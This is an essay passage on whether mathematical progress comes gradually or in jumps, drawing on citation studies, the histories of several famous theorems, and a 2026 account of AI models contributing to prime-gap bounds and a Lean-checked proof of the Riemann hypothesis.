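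On the other hand, one cause of jumps in technology has a close counterpart in mathematics. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record until one could fly far enough to cross the ocean. A method of proof can also improve for years before it is strong enough to solve a particular problem. The solution then looks sudden, as in the model of separate prerequisites, although the method improved gradually.

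### How unequal contributions are

Hanson's case for incremental progress relies partly on citations. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he pointed to a finding that citation counts have nearly the same distribution in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He argued that if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations, and he expected recent data not to show this.

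This is a reasonable test of whether contributions are more unequal in size in one field than in another, but it doesn't show how unequal they are overall. The common curve is close to a lognormal distribution, which can be very unequal. For illustration, if the natural logarithm of the citation count has a standard deviation of 1.2, the top 1% of papers receive 13% of all citations and the top 10% receive 47%. Small contributions therefore dominate if only the top 1% of papers count as large, but large and small contributions have nearly equal shares if the top 10% do.

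Hanson himself raised the more serious problem that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of its advance. The most important paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better. All fields would have similar citation curves even if progress was far lumpier in some than in others. Hanson thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more direct evidence.

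### Whether a few researchers do most of the work

Progress can also be concentrated in a few people. The Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, is that top research depends on a mass of modest contributions by ordinary scientists. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, is that important work builds mainly on earlier important work by a few people. Funders who accept the Newton hypothesis have a reason to concentrate money on the best researchers, if they can identify them.

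In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, the sociologists Cole and Cole (1972) studied citations in physics and concluded, contrary to Ortega, that a fairly small number of physicists produced the work on which later discoveries were based. Even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, tested the two hypotheses on about 870,000 papers from 2003 and nearly ten million of their references. They sorted both the papers and the cited works by citation count. The most-cited 1% of papers drew more heavily on highly cited work than ordinary papers did, whereas the Ortega hypothesis predicted that both groups would rely equally on work of middling impact.

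To check whether authors simply cite whatever is already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with references from 2002 only, which were too new for the citing authors to know how famous they would become. The results hardly changed.

The pattern was much weaker in the physical sciences, a group that included mathematics and computer science, than in the life and health sciences. Less than 20% of the references in the physical sciences went to the most-cited 1% of papers. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledged that top papers also cited a notable amount of medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it. The blog Nintil sums up the Newton hypothesis as "Most science does not matter", but the citation studies don't establish anything that strong. A proof may need a minor lemma as much as it needs a famous theorem, even if whoever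 proved the lemma never does anything else of note.

Citations also miss work that a field has absorbed. Mathematicians use calculus without citing Newton, and they use standard textbook techniques without citing the people who worked them out. This hides contributions by both famous and obscure researchers, so it doesn't clearly favour either hypothesis. Copying references from other papers probably favours the Newton side, because it gives extra citations to works that already have many. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced mistakes through the literature on the Ortega hypothesis and found evidence that authors were citing works they had not examined.

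Kang and colleagues' knowledge quantification index recovers some of the absorbed work by giving a paper credit for the papers that cite it, the papers that cite those, and so on. For a whole field, the index is the difference between two kinds of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It estimates how much the citations reduce uncertainty by organising the papers into lines of descent.

They applied the index to 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. The number of publications grew exponentially, but knowledge on this measure grew roughly linearly. Its growth rate changed at certain points, usually soon after a field produced a highly disruptive paper, meaning one that later authors cite without also citing the work it built on. Knowledge then grew steadily at the new rate. On this account, a breakthrough matters mostly because it changes the pace of the ordinary work that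 follows. Grace found something similar in technology. Of the 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one such change.

The straight line may come partly from the index, because entropy is logarithmic. Doubling the number of equally important papers adds one bit however many there were before, so the entropy of a literature that doubles at regular intervals would rise at a steady rate even if nothing else about it changed. Taking the difference between two entropies may remove some of this effect, but Kang and colleagues did not show that it removes all of it.

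The same index makes individual contributions look very unequal, with 9.27% of publications supplying 90.73% of the knowledge. Growth can therefore look smooth across a whole field even when a small minority of papers accounts for most of it. Some of this inequality probably arises because older papers have had more time for later work to build on them. A fairer test of the two hypotheses would compare papers from the same year, decades after publication.

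## Famous theorems in mathematics and the work that led to them

The histories of individual theorems show which results and methods mathematicians already had when they solved a problem. Statistics on how long problems took to solve leave this out. The steps in these histories are of roughly three kinds. A reformulation replaces the problem with another that may be easier to solve. A new tool is a method or theorem that makes some argument possible for the first time. A final assembly combines existing results into a complete proof. If solutions come from accumulation, the last step should be mostly assembly, whereas if they come from breakthroughs, it should contain a large new idea.

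### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians spent three centuries proving this for particular exponents. Leonhard Euler published a proof for *n* = 3 in 1770. Around 1850 Ernst Kummer proved it for every prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67, and by 1993 mathematicians had used computers to extend his approach to exponents up to four million. The eventual proof needed only the oldest of these results, for *n* = 3 and *n* = 4, even though the work as a whole looks like steady accumulation.

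The successful route began with elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² + y = x³ − x². For a prime *p*, we can count the pairs (x, y) that satisfy the equation when only remainders on division by *p* matter. For *p* = 2, 3 and 5 there happen to be four pairs each time, so *p* minus the count gives −2, −1 and 1. Now take an infinite product that seems to have nothing to do with the curve:

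q × (1 − q)²(1 − q¹¹)² × (1 − q²)²(1 − q²²)² × (1 − q³)²(1 − q³³)² × …

The product expands to a series that begins q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵. The coefficients of q², q³ and q⁵ are −2, −1 and 1, and the match continues for every prime. The series is a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function.

In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama suggested a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms. Goro Shimura turned the suggestion into the modularity conjecture, that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a matching modular form. It reformulated questions about elliptic curves, and nobody proposed it with Fermat's Last Theorem in mind.

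Gerhard Frey supplied the link to Fermat's Last Theorem in 1984. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime *p* of at least 5, then y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would be an elliptic curve with such odd properties that it ought to have no matching modular form. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what Frey's argument lacked, and Kenneth Ribet proved the missing piece in 1986 by showing that a form matching Frey's curve would imply the existence of a much simpler one, of a type known not to exist. This second reformulation turned Fermat's problem from an isolated puzzle into a consequence of a central conjecture.

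Andrew Wiles began work on the conjecture that summer and kept it almost entirely secret for seven years. His starting point was a theorem that Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved around 1980. It implies that, for many curves, the match with a modular form holds if one looks only at remainders on division by 3. Wiles had to lift this to remainders on division by 9, 27 and every higher power of 3, which would make the match exact. He developed a new method for this, building on Barry Mazur's theory from the 1980s of how such partial matches extend. He could not handle the curves for which the Langlands–Tunnell starting point failed until May 1993, when he found a way to start from remainders on division by 5 instead.

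Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Within months, questions from Nick Katz, who was checking the manuscript, exposed a gap in an estimate on which the lifting argument depended. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor tried to repair it for most of a year, during which even Wiles, who knew the proof best, could not tell whether it was nearly finished or would never work. In September 1994 he realised that an approach he had dropped years earlier supplied what the failed one lacked, and he and Taylor completed the proof.

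### The Poincaré conjecture

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere, the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre in four-dimensional space. Any loop on the surface of an ordinary ball can shrink to a point without leaving the surface, but a loop around the hole of a doughnut can't. The Poincaré conjecture is that a three-dimensional space of finite size with no edges must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point.

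Stephen Smale proved the analogue of the Poincaré conjecture for five or more dimensions in 1961, and Michael Freedman proved it for four in 1982. Only the original three-dimensional case remained, but these results were not steps towards proving it, because their methods needed more room than three dimensions provide.

Around 1980 William Thurston proposed a more general conjecture that included Poincaré's as one case. He conjectured that every finite three-dimensional space without edges can be cut in a standard way into pieces, each with one of eight uniform geometries. He proved this for a large class of spaces, so there was now a lot of evidence for the general conjecture.

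Richard Hamilton introduced the main tool in 1982. His Ricci flow changes a space's geometry over time according to the equation

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here *g* is the rule for measuring distances in the space, and Ric(*g*) describes a kind of average of its curvature. The flow evens out curvature much as heat evens out temperature. A round three-dimensional sphere of radius *r*₀ shrinks according to r² = r₀² − 4t and disappears when *t* reaches r₀²/4. Hamilton proved that if Ric(*g*) is positive everywhere at the start, the space becomes rounder as it shrinks. If every loop in the space can also shrink to a point, the space must therefore have been a sphere all along.

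On other spaces, the flow can break down. A space shaped like a dumbbell, for example, may pinch off at the neck long before its two ends are round. Hamilton planned to stop the flow just before a pinch, cut the neck, cap the ends and start again, a procedure he called surgery. It works only if mathematicians know what every possible pinch looks like. By the mid-1990s Hamilton had narrowed the possibilities a great deal, but he couldn't exclude one shape, based on a surface called the cigar, and nobody could rule out an endless series of surgeries.

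Grigori Perelman removed both obstacles in three papers that he posted online between November 2002 and July 2003. He introduced a quantity resembling entropy that can only increase as the space flows. He used it to show that no region could become too thin for its curvature, which ruled out the cigar. He then showed that only finitely many surgeries can happen in any finite time, and that a space of the kind Poincaré described disappears after finitely many of them. Running the surgeries backwards rebuilds the original space out of spheres. Other mathematicians took about three years to check the details.

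Perelman refused the million-dollar prize for the solution in 2010, partly because he considered Hamilton's contribution as great as his own. He did need the flow, the surgery and most of Hamilton's catalogue of pinches. But the programme could not advance without the entropy-like quantity, which mathematicians had not found in twenty years of work.

### Bounded gaps between primes

Near a large number *x*, the average gap between consecutive primes is about ln *x*, which is roughly 230 near 10¹⁰⁰. The twin prime conjecture says that gaps of 2 still occur infinitely often. Before 2013, nobody had proved that infinitely many gaps are smaller than some fixed number, however large.

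Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım came close in 2005, two years after Goldston and Yıldırım had withdrawn an earlier attempt. They proved that some gaps are smaller than any given fraction of the average, however small the fraction. Their method starts with a pattern of *k* shifts, such as 0, 2 and 6, and considers *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 6 together. (The pattern 0, 2, 4 is useless because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3.) Each *n* gets a weight, never negative, that favours numbers likely to be prime. The calculation then adds up

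(number of primes in the pattern at *n* − 1) × weight of *n*

for every *n* between *x* and 2*x*. If the total is positive, at least one *n* has two primes in its pattern, since otherwise every term would be zero or negative.

To calculate the total, mathematicians need to know that primes are spread evenly among the possible remainders when divided by many different numbers. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 guarantees this, on average, for divisors up to about x^(1/2). Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım showed that the same result with any exponent above 1/2 would prove that infinitely many gaps between consecutive primes are smaller than some fixed bound. Their work provided a new tool and also reduced the bounded-gaps problem to raising that exponent.

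In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. His proof depended on showing that primes up to x are spread evenly, on average, among the possible remainders for divisors up to a power of x slightly above 1/2. He considered only divisors without large prime factors and reached an exponent of 1/2 + 1/584, which was enough to show that shifted copies of a pattern of 3.5 million numbers contain at least two primes infinitely often. Within months Polymath8, an open online collaboration started by Terence Tao, sharpened Zhang's estimates and reduced the bound to 4,680.

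That November, James Maynard lowered the bound to 600 with more flexible weights, which account separately for the factors of each number in the pattern. Tao independently found a similar method around the same time. Maynard no longer needed Zhang's estimates. Stadlmann (2026) notes in *Bounded gaps between primes* that Maynard's proof used the older Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, as did Polymath8's proof of the bound of 246 in 2014. So everything Maynard's idea required had been available since 2005, and Zhang's success may have mattered partly because it drew attention to the problem.

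The calculations behind these bounds show how gradual improvement can produce a sudden theorem. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, explains that the quantity *M*ₖ measures how well the best weights perform on a pattern of *k* numbers. It grows slowly with *k*, and the method proves nothing about pairs of primes until *M*ₖ exceeds 4. Polymath8 could show that it was at least 3.986 for 53 numbers and 4.002 for 54, so they had a theorem only once the pattern reached 54 numbers. A further trick reduced the number to 50, and the shortest usable pattern of 50 numbers has length 246.

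The record stood there for twelve years. According to *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, mathematicians came to regard the problem as saturated, meaning that further progress would take enormous computing power. Julia Stadlmann then spent two years, without AI, finding a way to combine Zhang-type estimates with the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. At the end of August 2026 she posted a proof that uses 49 numbers and lowers the bound to 240. She presented it as a modest proof of concept and thought the method could go further.

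The bound fell further within days. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* gives a proof by the model GPT-6 Astra that 40 numbers are enough, which lowers the bound to 186. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who directed the work, told 韩扬眉 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！*, that the model had reached 240 by 15 August and 188 fairly quickly after that, and that going from 188 to 186 was the hardest step. On 3 September the company Axiom Math announced 212 and Anthropic announced 188. The lowest bound so far appears to be 182, from *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that GPT-6 Astra produced the next day after the mathematician Romyar Sharifi prompted it.

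This cluster of results may be another sign of separate prerequisites, since OpenAI's proof used estimates Stadlmann had published earlier, and Lewulis mentions another preprint, by Hanxin Zhang, that also reached 240. But powerful AI models had become available to everyone at the same time, which could produce a cluster by itself. Lewulis also found that a simple formula for the weights could match the results of Polymath8's heavy calculations. For three primes instead of two, the formula cut the best bound from 396,504 to 31,140, and another preprint soon reached 20,370. Some of the twelve-year stall was therefore probably due more to lack of interest than to difficulty.

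Mathematicians have covered more than 99.999% of the distance from 70 million to 2, but that percentage is almost useless for judging how close they are to proving the twin prime conjecture. Sieves, the family of methods used in all this work, can't by themselves distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number, a limitation known as the parity problem. Even if mathematicians assume a strong unproved conjecture about how primes are distributed, the method can't lower the bound below 6. Su himself said that 186 was not a major breakthrough and that Zhang's proof of any finite bound meant far more than the figure of 70 million.

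Tao drew a different lesson from the race and urged AI companies to compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions. As 梦晨 reports, he imagined a history in which AI had arrived twenty years earlier and Zhang, unable to compete, never got his chance. His worry is reasonable, because the ideas in Zhang's and Maynard's proofs allowed others to continue.

### The Weil conjectures

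OpenAI wrote its proof of the 186 bound in Lean, except for some numerical calculations and some estimates that the Lean proof takes as given. Those estimates go back to Pierre Deligne's 1973 proof of the last of the Weil conjectures.

André Weil stated the conjectures in 1949. They concern finite fields, number systems with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For each prime *p* there is one with *p* elements, one with *p*², one with *p*³ and so on. The elliptic curve y² + y = x³ − x² has 5 solutions in the field with 2 elements if we include an extra point "at infinity". In the fields with 4, 8 and 16 elements it has 5, 5 and 25. One formula gives the whole infinite list:

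number of solutions in the field with 2ʳ elements = 2ʳ + 1 − αʳ − βʳ

where α = −1 + i and β = −1 − i. Weil conjectured that, for a very wide class of equations, a finite list of numbers like α and β always determines all the counts. He also predicted a symmetry in this list and the exact size of each number in it, always a power of √p. (Here both have size √2.) The statement about sizes resembles the Riemann hypothesis and was the hardest part. Weil had already proved everything for curves.

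He also suggested a route to a general proof. Raising every coordinate of a point to the power *p* leaves the point unchanged exactly when its coordinates all belong to the field with *p* elements. Counting solutions in that field is therefore the same as counting the points that this transformation leaves fixed. Topologists could already count fixed points with a formula that uses cohomology, an algebraic way of recording the holes in a shape. The approach was promising, but nobody knew what cohomology could mean for equations over finite fields.

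Alexander Grothendieck set out to create the theory Weil had suggested. From 1958 he rebuilt algebraic geometry on objects called schemes, which let mathematicians treat equations over the whole numbers, finite fields and the complex numbers in the same way. With Michael Artin and others he then constructed étale cohomology, which had the required properties. By 1965 they had used it to derive the fixed-point formula, the finite list and the symmetry. Bernard Dwork had proved in 1960, by different methods, that the list is finite, so at least part of the problem didn't need the new framework.

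Only the sizes were left. Grothendieck expected them to follow from some further statements, the standard conjectures, which he could not prove. Deligne, his former student, found a way around them with an idea that Robert Rankin had used in 1939 to study modular forms. In outline, suppose the aim is to show that |α| is at most p^(w/2), but the available methods give only a slightly weaker bound for each even power of α:

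|α|^(2k) ≤ p^(kw + 1)

Taking the 2*k*-th root of both sides gives |α| ≤ p^(w/2 + 1/(2*k*)). As *k* grows, the unwanted 1/(2*k*) tends to 0. Deligne's achievement was to obtain bounds of this kind, which required nearly all of Grothendieck's machinery. His last step therefore combined existing tools with an idea from a part of mathematics that Grothendieck's programme had not used. Grothendieck was disappointed, because he had hoped that the general theory would yield the whole proof.

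### How close the problems looked

Ten years before each solution, mathematicians had some of what they would need:

| Theorem, and when it fell | Ten years earlier | Available by then | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 1994 | 1984 | Modularity conjecture, Langlands–Tunnell theorem, Frey's proposed link | Ribet's theorem, and any method for proving modularity |
| Poincaré conjecture, 2003 | 1993 | Thurston's conjecture, Ricci flow, ideas about surgery | Control of the pinches and of the number of surgeries |
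| Bounded prime gaps, 2013 | 2003 | Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, and estimates from the 1980s that passed 1/2 in special cases | A sieve that could use such estimates |
| Weil conjectures, 1973 | 1963 | Schemes, much of étale cohomology, Dwork's result | The fixed-point formula and the sizes |

Experts in 1984 would not have said that a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was close. Even after Frey's lecture, most of them thought the modularity conjecture was out of reach. Ribet, who proved that the conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem, later said he had been one of them. The prime gap problem looked no closer to a solution in 2003, when the announced advance had just been found to contain an error. By 2005 specialists could say precisely what was missing, but several tried to supply it and failed, and few of them knew the person who eventually succeeded.

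For the other two problems, experts had a programme and could name its main obstacles, but they could not have predicted when the solution would come. Hamilton's difficulties in the 1990s might have lasted two years or fifty. Grothendieck was right that his theory would lead to a proof but wrong about how that proof would be completed. In this small sample, experts were better at identifying what was missing than at judging how hard it would be to find.

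In all four cases, the last stage relied on other people's reformulations and tools, some of them decades old, but it also required something new. Wiles had to invent a way to lift partial matches, Perelman needed his entropy-like quantity, and Zhang had to get past 1/2. This fits a chain of steps with a hard last step better than a set of separate prerequisites. It also explains why no rival finished Fermat's Last Theorem or the Poincaré conjecture at about the same time.

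### Whether mathematics has revolutions

In 1975 the historian Michael Crowe proposed ten "laws" about how mathematics changes. The tenth was that revolutions never occur in mathematics. He argued that a revolution has to permanently overthrow something, such as a king, a constitution or a theory. Mathematicians who accepted non-Euclidean geometry in the nineteenth century kept Euclid's theorems, which are still true of flat space, whereas chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release. Crowe allowed for revolutions in notation, methods and standards of rigour, which he did not count as part of mathematics itself.

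Joseph Dauben replied in 1984 that a revolution need not discard anything. One of his two main examples was the Greek discovery that the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure. The older Greek theory of proportion covered only ratios of whole numbers, so it could no longer serve as the general theory of lengths. Its theorems survived, but a new theory by Eudoxus took its place. The other example was Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, which left earlier results intact but greatly enlarged what mathematicians could study.

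The philosopher Donald Gillies, who edited a 1992 collection of papers on whether revolutions occur in mathematics, used political history to distinguish two kinds of revolution. The Russian revolution removed the tsars for good, whereas Britain and France both restored their kings after a revolution, with less power than before. Much of the disagreement between Crowe and Dauben disappears once it is clear that Crowe had the Russian kind in mind and Dauben the other.

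Scholars also disagree about how quickly revolutions happen. Corfield (2022), in *Thomas Kuhn, Modern Mathematics and the Dynamics of Reason*, notes that Kuhn still thought revolutionary change was relatively sudden and could not be experienced one step at a time. In Gillies's collection, however, the historian Jeremy Gray described a revolution in nineteenth-century mathematics that was "long, slow", and without organised leadership. Mathematicians went on studying what looked like the same objects, but completely changed how they defined and analysed them. Corfield attributes this change to years of struggle and hundreds of separate insights. He also suggests that a mature subject has so many past successes to preserve that radical change becomes visible only over decades.

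For a research planner, how quickly an advance happens matters more than whether it discards earlier work. Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry was a revolution by Dauben's definition but not by Crowe's, since the old theorems survived. It took far too long to resemble Kuhn's sudden change of view. It was certainly a very large advance, but it came in stages that a funder could have followed.

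### What famous successes leave out

These four theorems are famous partly because somebody proved them, so looking only at them makes the programmes behind them seem more reliable than they were. Suppose fifty open problems each have a promising programme with a known obstacle, and mathematicians solve five of them within ten years. A historian who studies only the five solved problems will find a promising programme behind each one, even though the other 45 problems also had promising programmes and remain unsolved.

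Theorems also take time to become famous. *Progress Studies in Mathematics*, a blog post about measuring mathematical progress, cites a list of the 100 greatest theorems. More than 75 of them date from before 1900, although mathematicians have published millions more papers since then. The post points out that later generations choose which old theorems to hand down. A list made that way overrepresents results that turned out to matter and gives little sense of what a typical decade of work looked like.

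Failed attempts at the same problems partly correct the picture given by the successful ones. Kummer's approach to Fermat's Last Theorem produced partial results for about 140 years but never led to a general proof. In 1988 Yoichi Miyaoka announced a proof based on an analogy with geometry, and other mathematicians soon found a serious error. Colin Rourke and Eduardo Rêgo announced a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 1986 that also failed. At the time, an outsider could reasonably have thought that either of these announced proofs was closer to success than the work of Wiles, who had published nothing about his attempt, or Hamilton, who was still trying to understand the pinches that form in Ricci flow.

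## The Riemann hypothesis, from partial results to proof

Kummer's partial results on Fermat's Last Theorem were a misleading guide to how close a proof was. Mathematicians had two numerical measures of partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, one of which goes back to 1896. The 2026 proof makes it possible to compare both with what happened.

### What the hypothesis says

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version of the hypothesis. Primes near *x* are about ln *x* apart on average, so suppose each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to *n* differs from what these chances predict by little more than √*n*. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, and the error would be around 10⁵⁰, so the prediction would get roughly the first half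 of the digits right.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians can extend to almost all complex numbers *s*. It equals zero at infinitely many points whose real part lies between 0 and 1. These zeros are symmetric about the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. A zero with real part β can cause an error of roughly n^β in the predicted number of primes. Riemann's hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie exactly on the critical line, which makes the error as small as the symmetry allows. The generalized hypothesis extends this to Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of zeta that describe primes with a given remainder, such as those that leave 1 on division by 4.

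### Two measures of partial progress

The first measure is the region that mathematicians know to be free of zeros. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin separately proved that no zero has real part 1, the right-hand edge of the possible range. Three years later de la Vallée Poussin cleared a thin margin beside that edge. At height *t*, meaning where the imaginary part is *t*, its width was

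c / ln t

for some constant *c*. In 1958 Ivan Vinogradov and Nikolai Korobov improved this, with a different constant, to

c / ((ln t)^(2/3) × (ln ln t)^(1/3))

If *t* goes from 100 digits to 100,000, the first margin shrinks a thousandfold and the second only about 130-fold. Both shrink towards zero, and for the next 68 years mathematicians improved the constant but not the form of the bound. At a height of 10¹⁰⁰, the known margin was about 0.001 wide, compared with the 0.5 that the hypothesis requires.

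The second measure is the proven share of zeros on the critical line. A rescaled version of zeta takes only real values there, so it must pass through zero wherever it changes sign. G. H. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, and in 1942 Atle Selberg proved that they make up a positive share of all zeros, though a tiny one. He multiplied zeta by a mollifier, a function that evens out zeta's fluctuations and makes the sign changes easier to count. Norman Levinson used a different counting method to reach one third in 1974. Brian Conrey passed two fifths in 1989, mainly by showing that a longer mollifier would still work, and by 2020 further refinements had raised the proven share to 41.6%.

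Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not have proved the hypothesis, because that share is a limit as the height increases. There are about 5 × 10¹⁵ zeros up to height 10¹⁵. If 30 million of them were off the line, and the number of exceptions grew only as the square root of the height, the share on the line would still tend to 100%.

The last large pre-AI advance improved neither measure. In 2024 Larry Guth and James Maynard lowered the limit on how many zeros up to height *T* can have a real part of 3/4 or more. They reduced it from about T^0.6, which Albert Ingham had established in 1940, to about T^0.56. For a height of 10¹⁵, ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the limit falls from a billion such zeros to about 200 million.

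### The events of 2026

In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician had asked it to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas all failed. In a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half and found the new bound instead. They combined recent papers on the spacing of zeros with one that Enrico Bombieri wrote in 2000 to get an expression in which zeros on the line count as positive and zeros off it as negative. The proof shows that the positive part must be large. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

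The first measure jumped on 6 October, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems (377 results by the count in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026)), including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker hypothesis requires only that a margin of some fixed width contain no zeros at any height. The proof shows that all zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line, which leaves a margin 1/8 wide. For primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, that limits the error to roughly 10⁸⁸, still far more than 10⁵⁰. But the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from the weaker one.

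Mathematicians had long expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn and other experts worked through the proof within two weeks and found that it connected old ideas, including some of Radziwiłł and Dunn's own techniques. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof is a nearly pure case of separate prerequisites, since the ideas were already in the literature but nobody had put them together.

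On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Lean proof he had found with Claude. It covers both the full hypothesis and the generalized one, and is about 17 million lines long. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an article by the Quanta writer Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted the months of expert guidance behind the proof with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

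The announcement prompted Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, to post a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis the same day, a year early. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been checking it for months and that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

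Masullo had worked on the draft for about twelve years, according to *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. One key calculation may be wrong, an inference fails, and the section meant for the main theorem contains only placeholder text. Masullo said he had known the draft had many errors and had planned to spend about a year revising it. By 25 November Conrad was describing a major revision. The draft is therefore not a second proof, though parts of it may survive.

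### Whether either measure pointed to the proof

| Date | Margin free of zeros | Proven share on the critical line |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Shrinks like 1/ln *t* | None |
| 1958 | Shrinks more slowly | Tiny |
| 1989 | Same shape as in 1958 | Just over 40% |
| 2020 | Same shape as in 1958 | 41.6% |
| August 2026 | Same shape as in 1958 | 67.2% |
| 6 October 2026 | 1/8 at every height | 67.2% |
| 20 November 2026 | 1/2 at every height | Every zero |

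At the end of 2025, neither measure indicated that a solution was near. The shape of the zero-free region had not changed since 1958. The proven share had risen by 0.8 percentage points between 1989 and 2020, and at that pace it would have taken about 2,300 years to reach 100%. A forecaster would have done better to ignore both measures and use the general rate at which famous conjectures are solved, about 1% a year.

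The two jumps in 2026 did give some warning of the proof, the first about three months ahead and the second about six weeks. The evening before the announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis. He advised against being sure of that, partly because of the October result. But AI models had produced both jumps, so the jumps may have been better evidence of what the models could do than of how close mathematics was to a proof. Anthropic may well have been right in August that its techniques probably wouldn't lead to a proof, but that remark would have been a poor guide to when one would arrive.

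Whether the earlier results fed into the proof is a separate matter. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three stages:

1. The hard stage is an upper bound. It concerns a weighted count of primes and their powers up to *x*, minus the expected value. Over certain long ranges of *x*, a combination of such differences never rises much above √*x*.
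2. A zero with real part β greater than 1/2 would make the combination swing up and down by about x^β, which would break the bound. So there are no zeros to the right of the critical line.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

This outline doesn't use the share of zeros on the line. It does use the zero-free region, in a sense, because the second stage extends that region to the critical line. But the upper bound comes from a different area of number theory. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the proof uses the full power of recent work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a large network of theorems and conjectures that links number theory to highly symmetric functions. Neither measure reflected the roughly fifty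 years mathematicians had spent building that theory.

The most direct contribution seems to have come from the October release. Besides the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, it contained an argument ruling out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of some Dirichlet *L*-functions extremely close to 1. Mathematicians had been unable to remove this one exception from the classical zero-free region for those functions. Alpöge recognised the argument as a simple relative of one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves over finite fields. Weil had already proved that case by other means.

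Stepanov built an auxiliary function with a repeated zero at every solution of the curve's equation. A function of limited degree can have only so many zeros, counting repeats, so there can't be too many solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in long chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. If this account is right, work on zero-free regions did help produce the proof, but only through a six-week-old result, and only because somebody saw an older method in it. Other mathematicians must understand the proof before they can confirm that history or say whether the last step needed a new concept.

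### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

The evidence that the theorem is true is about as strong as evidence in mathematics gets. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) confirmed that the formal statement expresses the classical hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checks that also cover the generalized hypothesis, with no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

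Such checks catch errors that readers can miss in a convincing text. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Aaronson noted that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract any AI result that came with a Lean proof.

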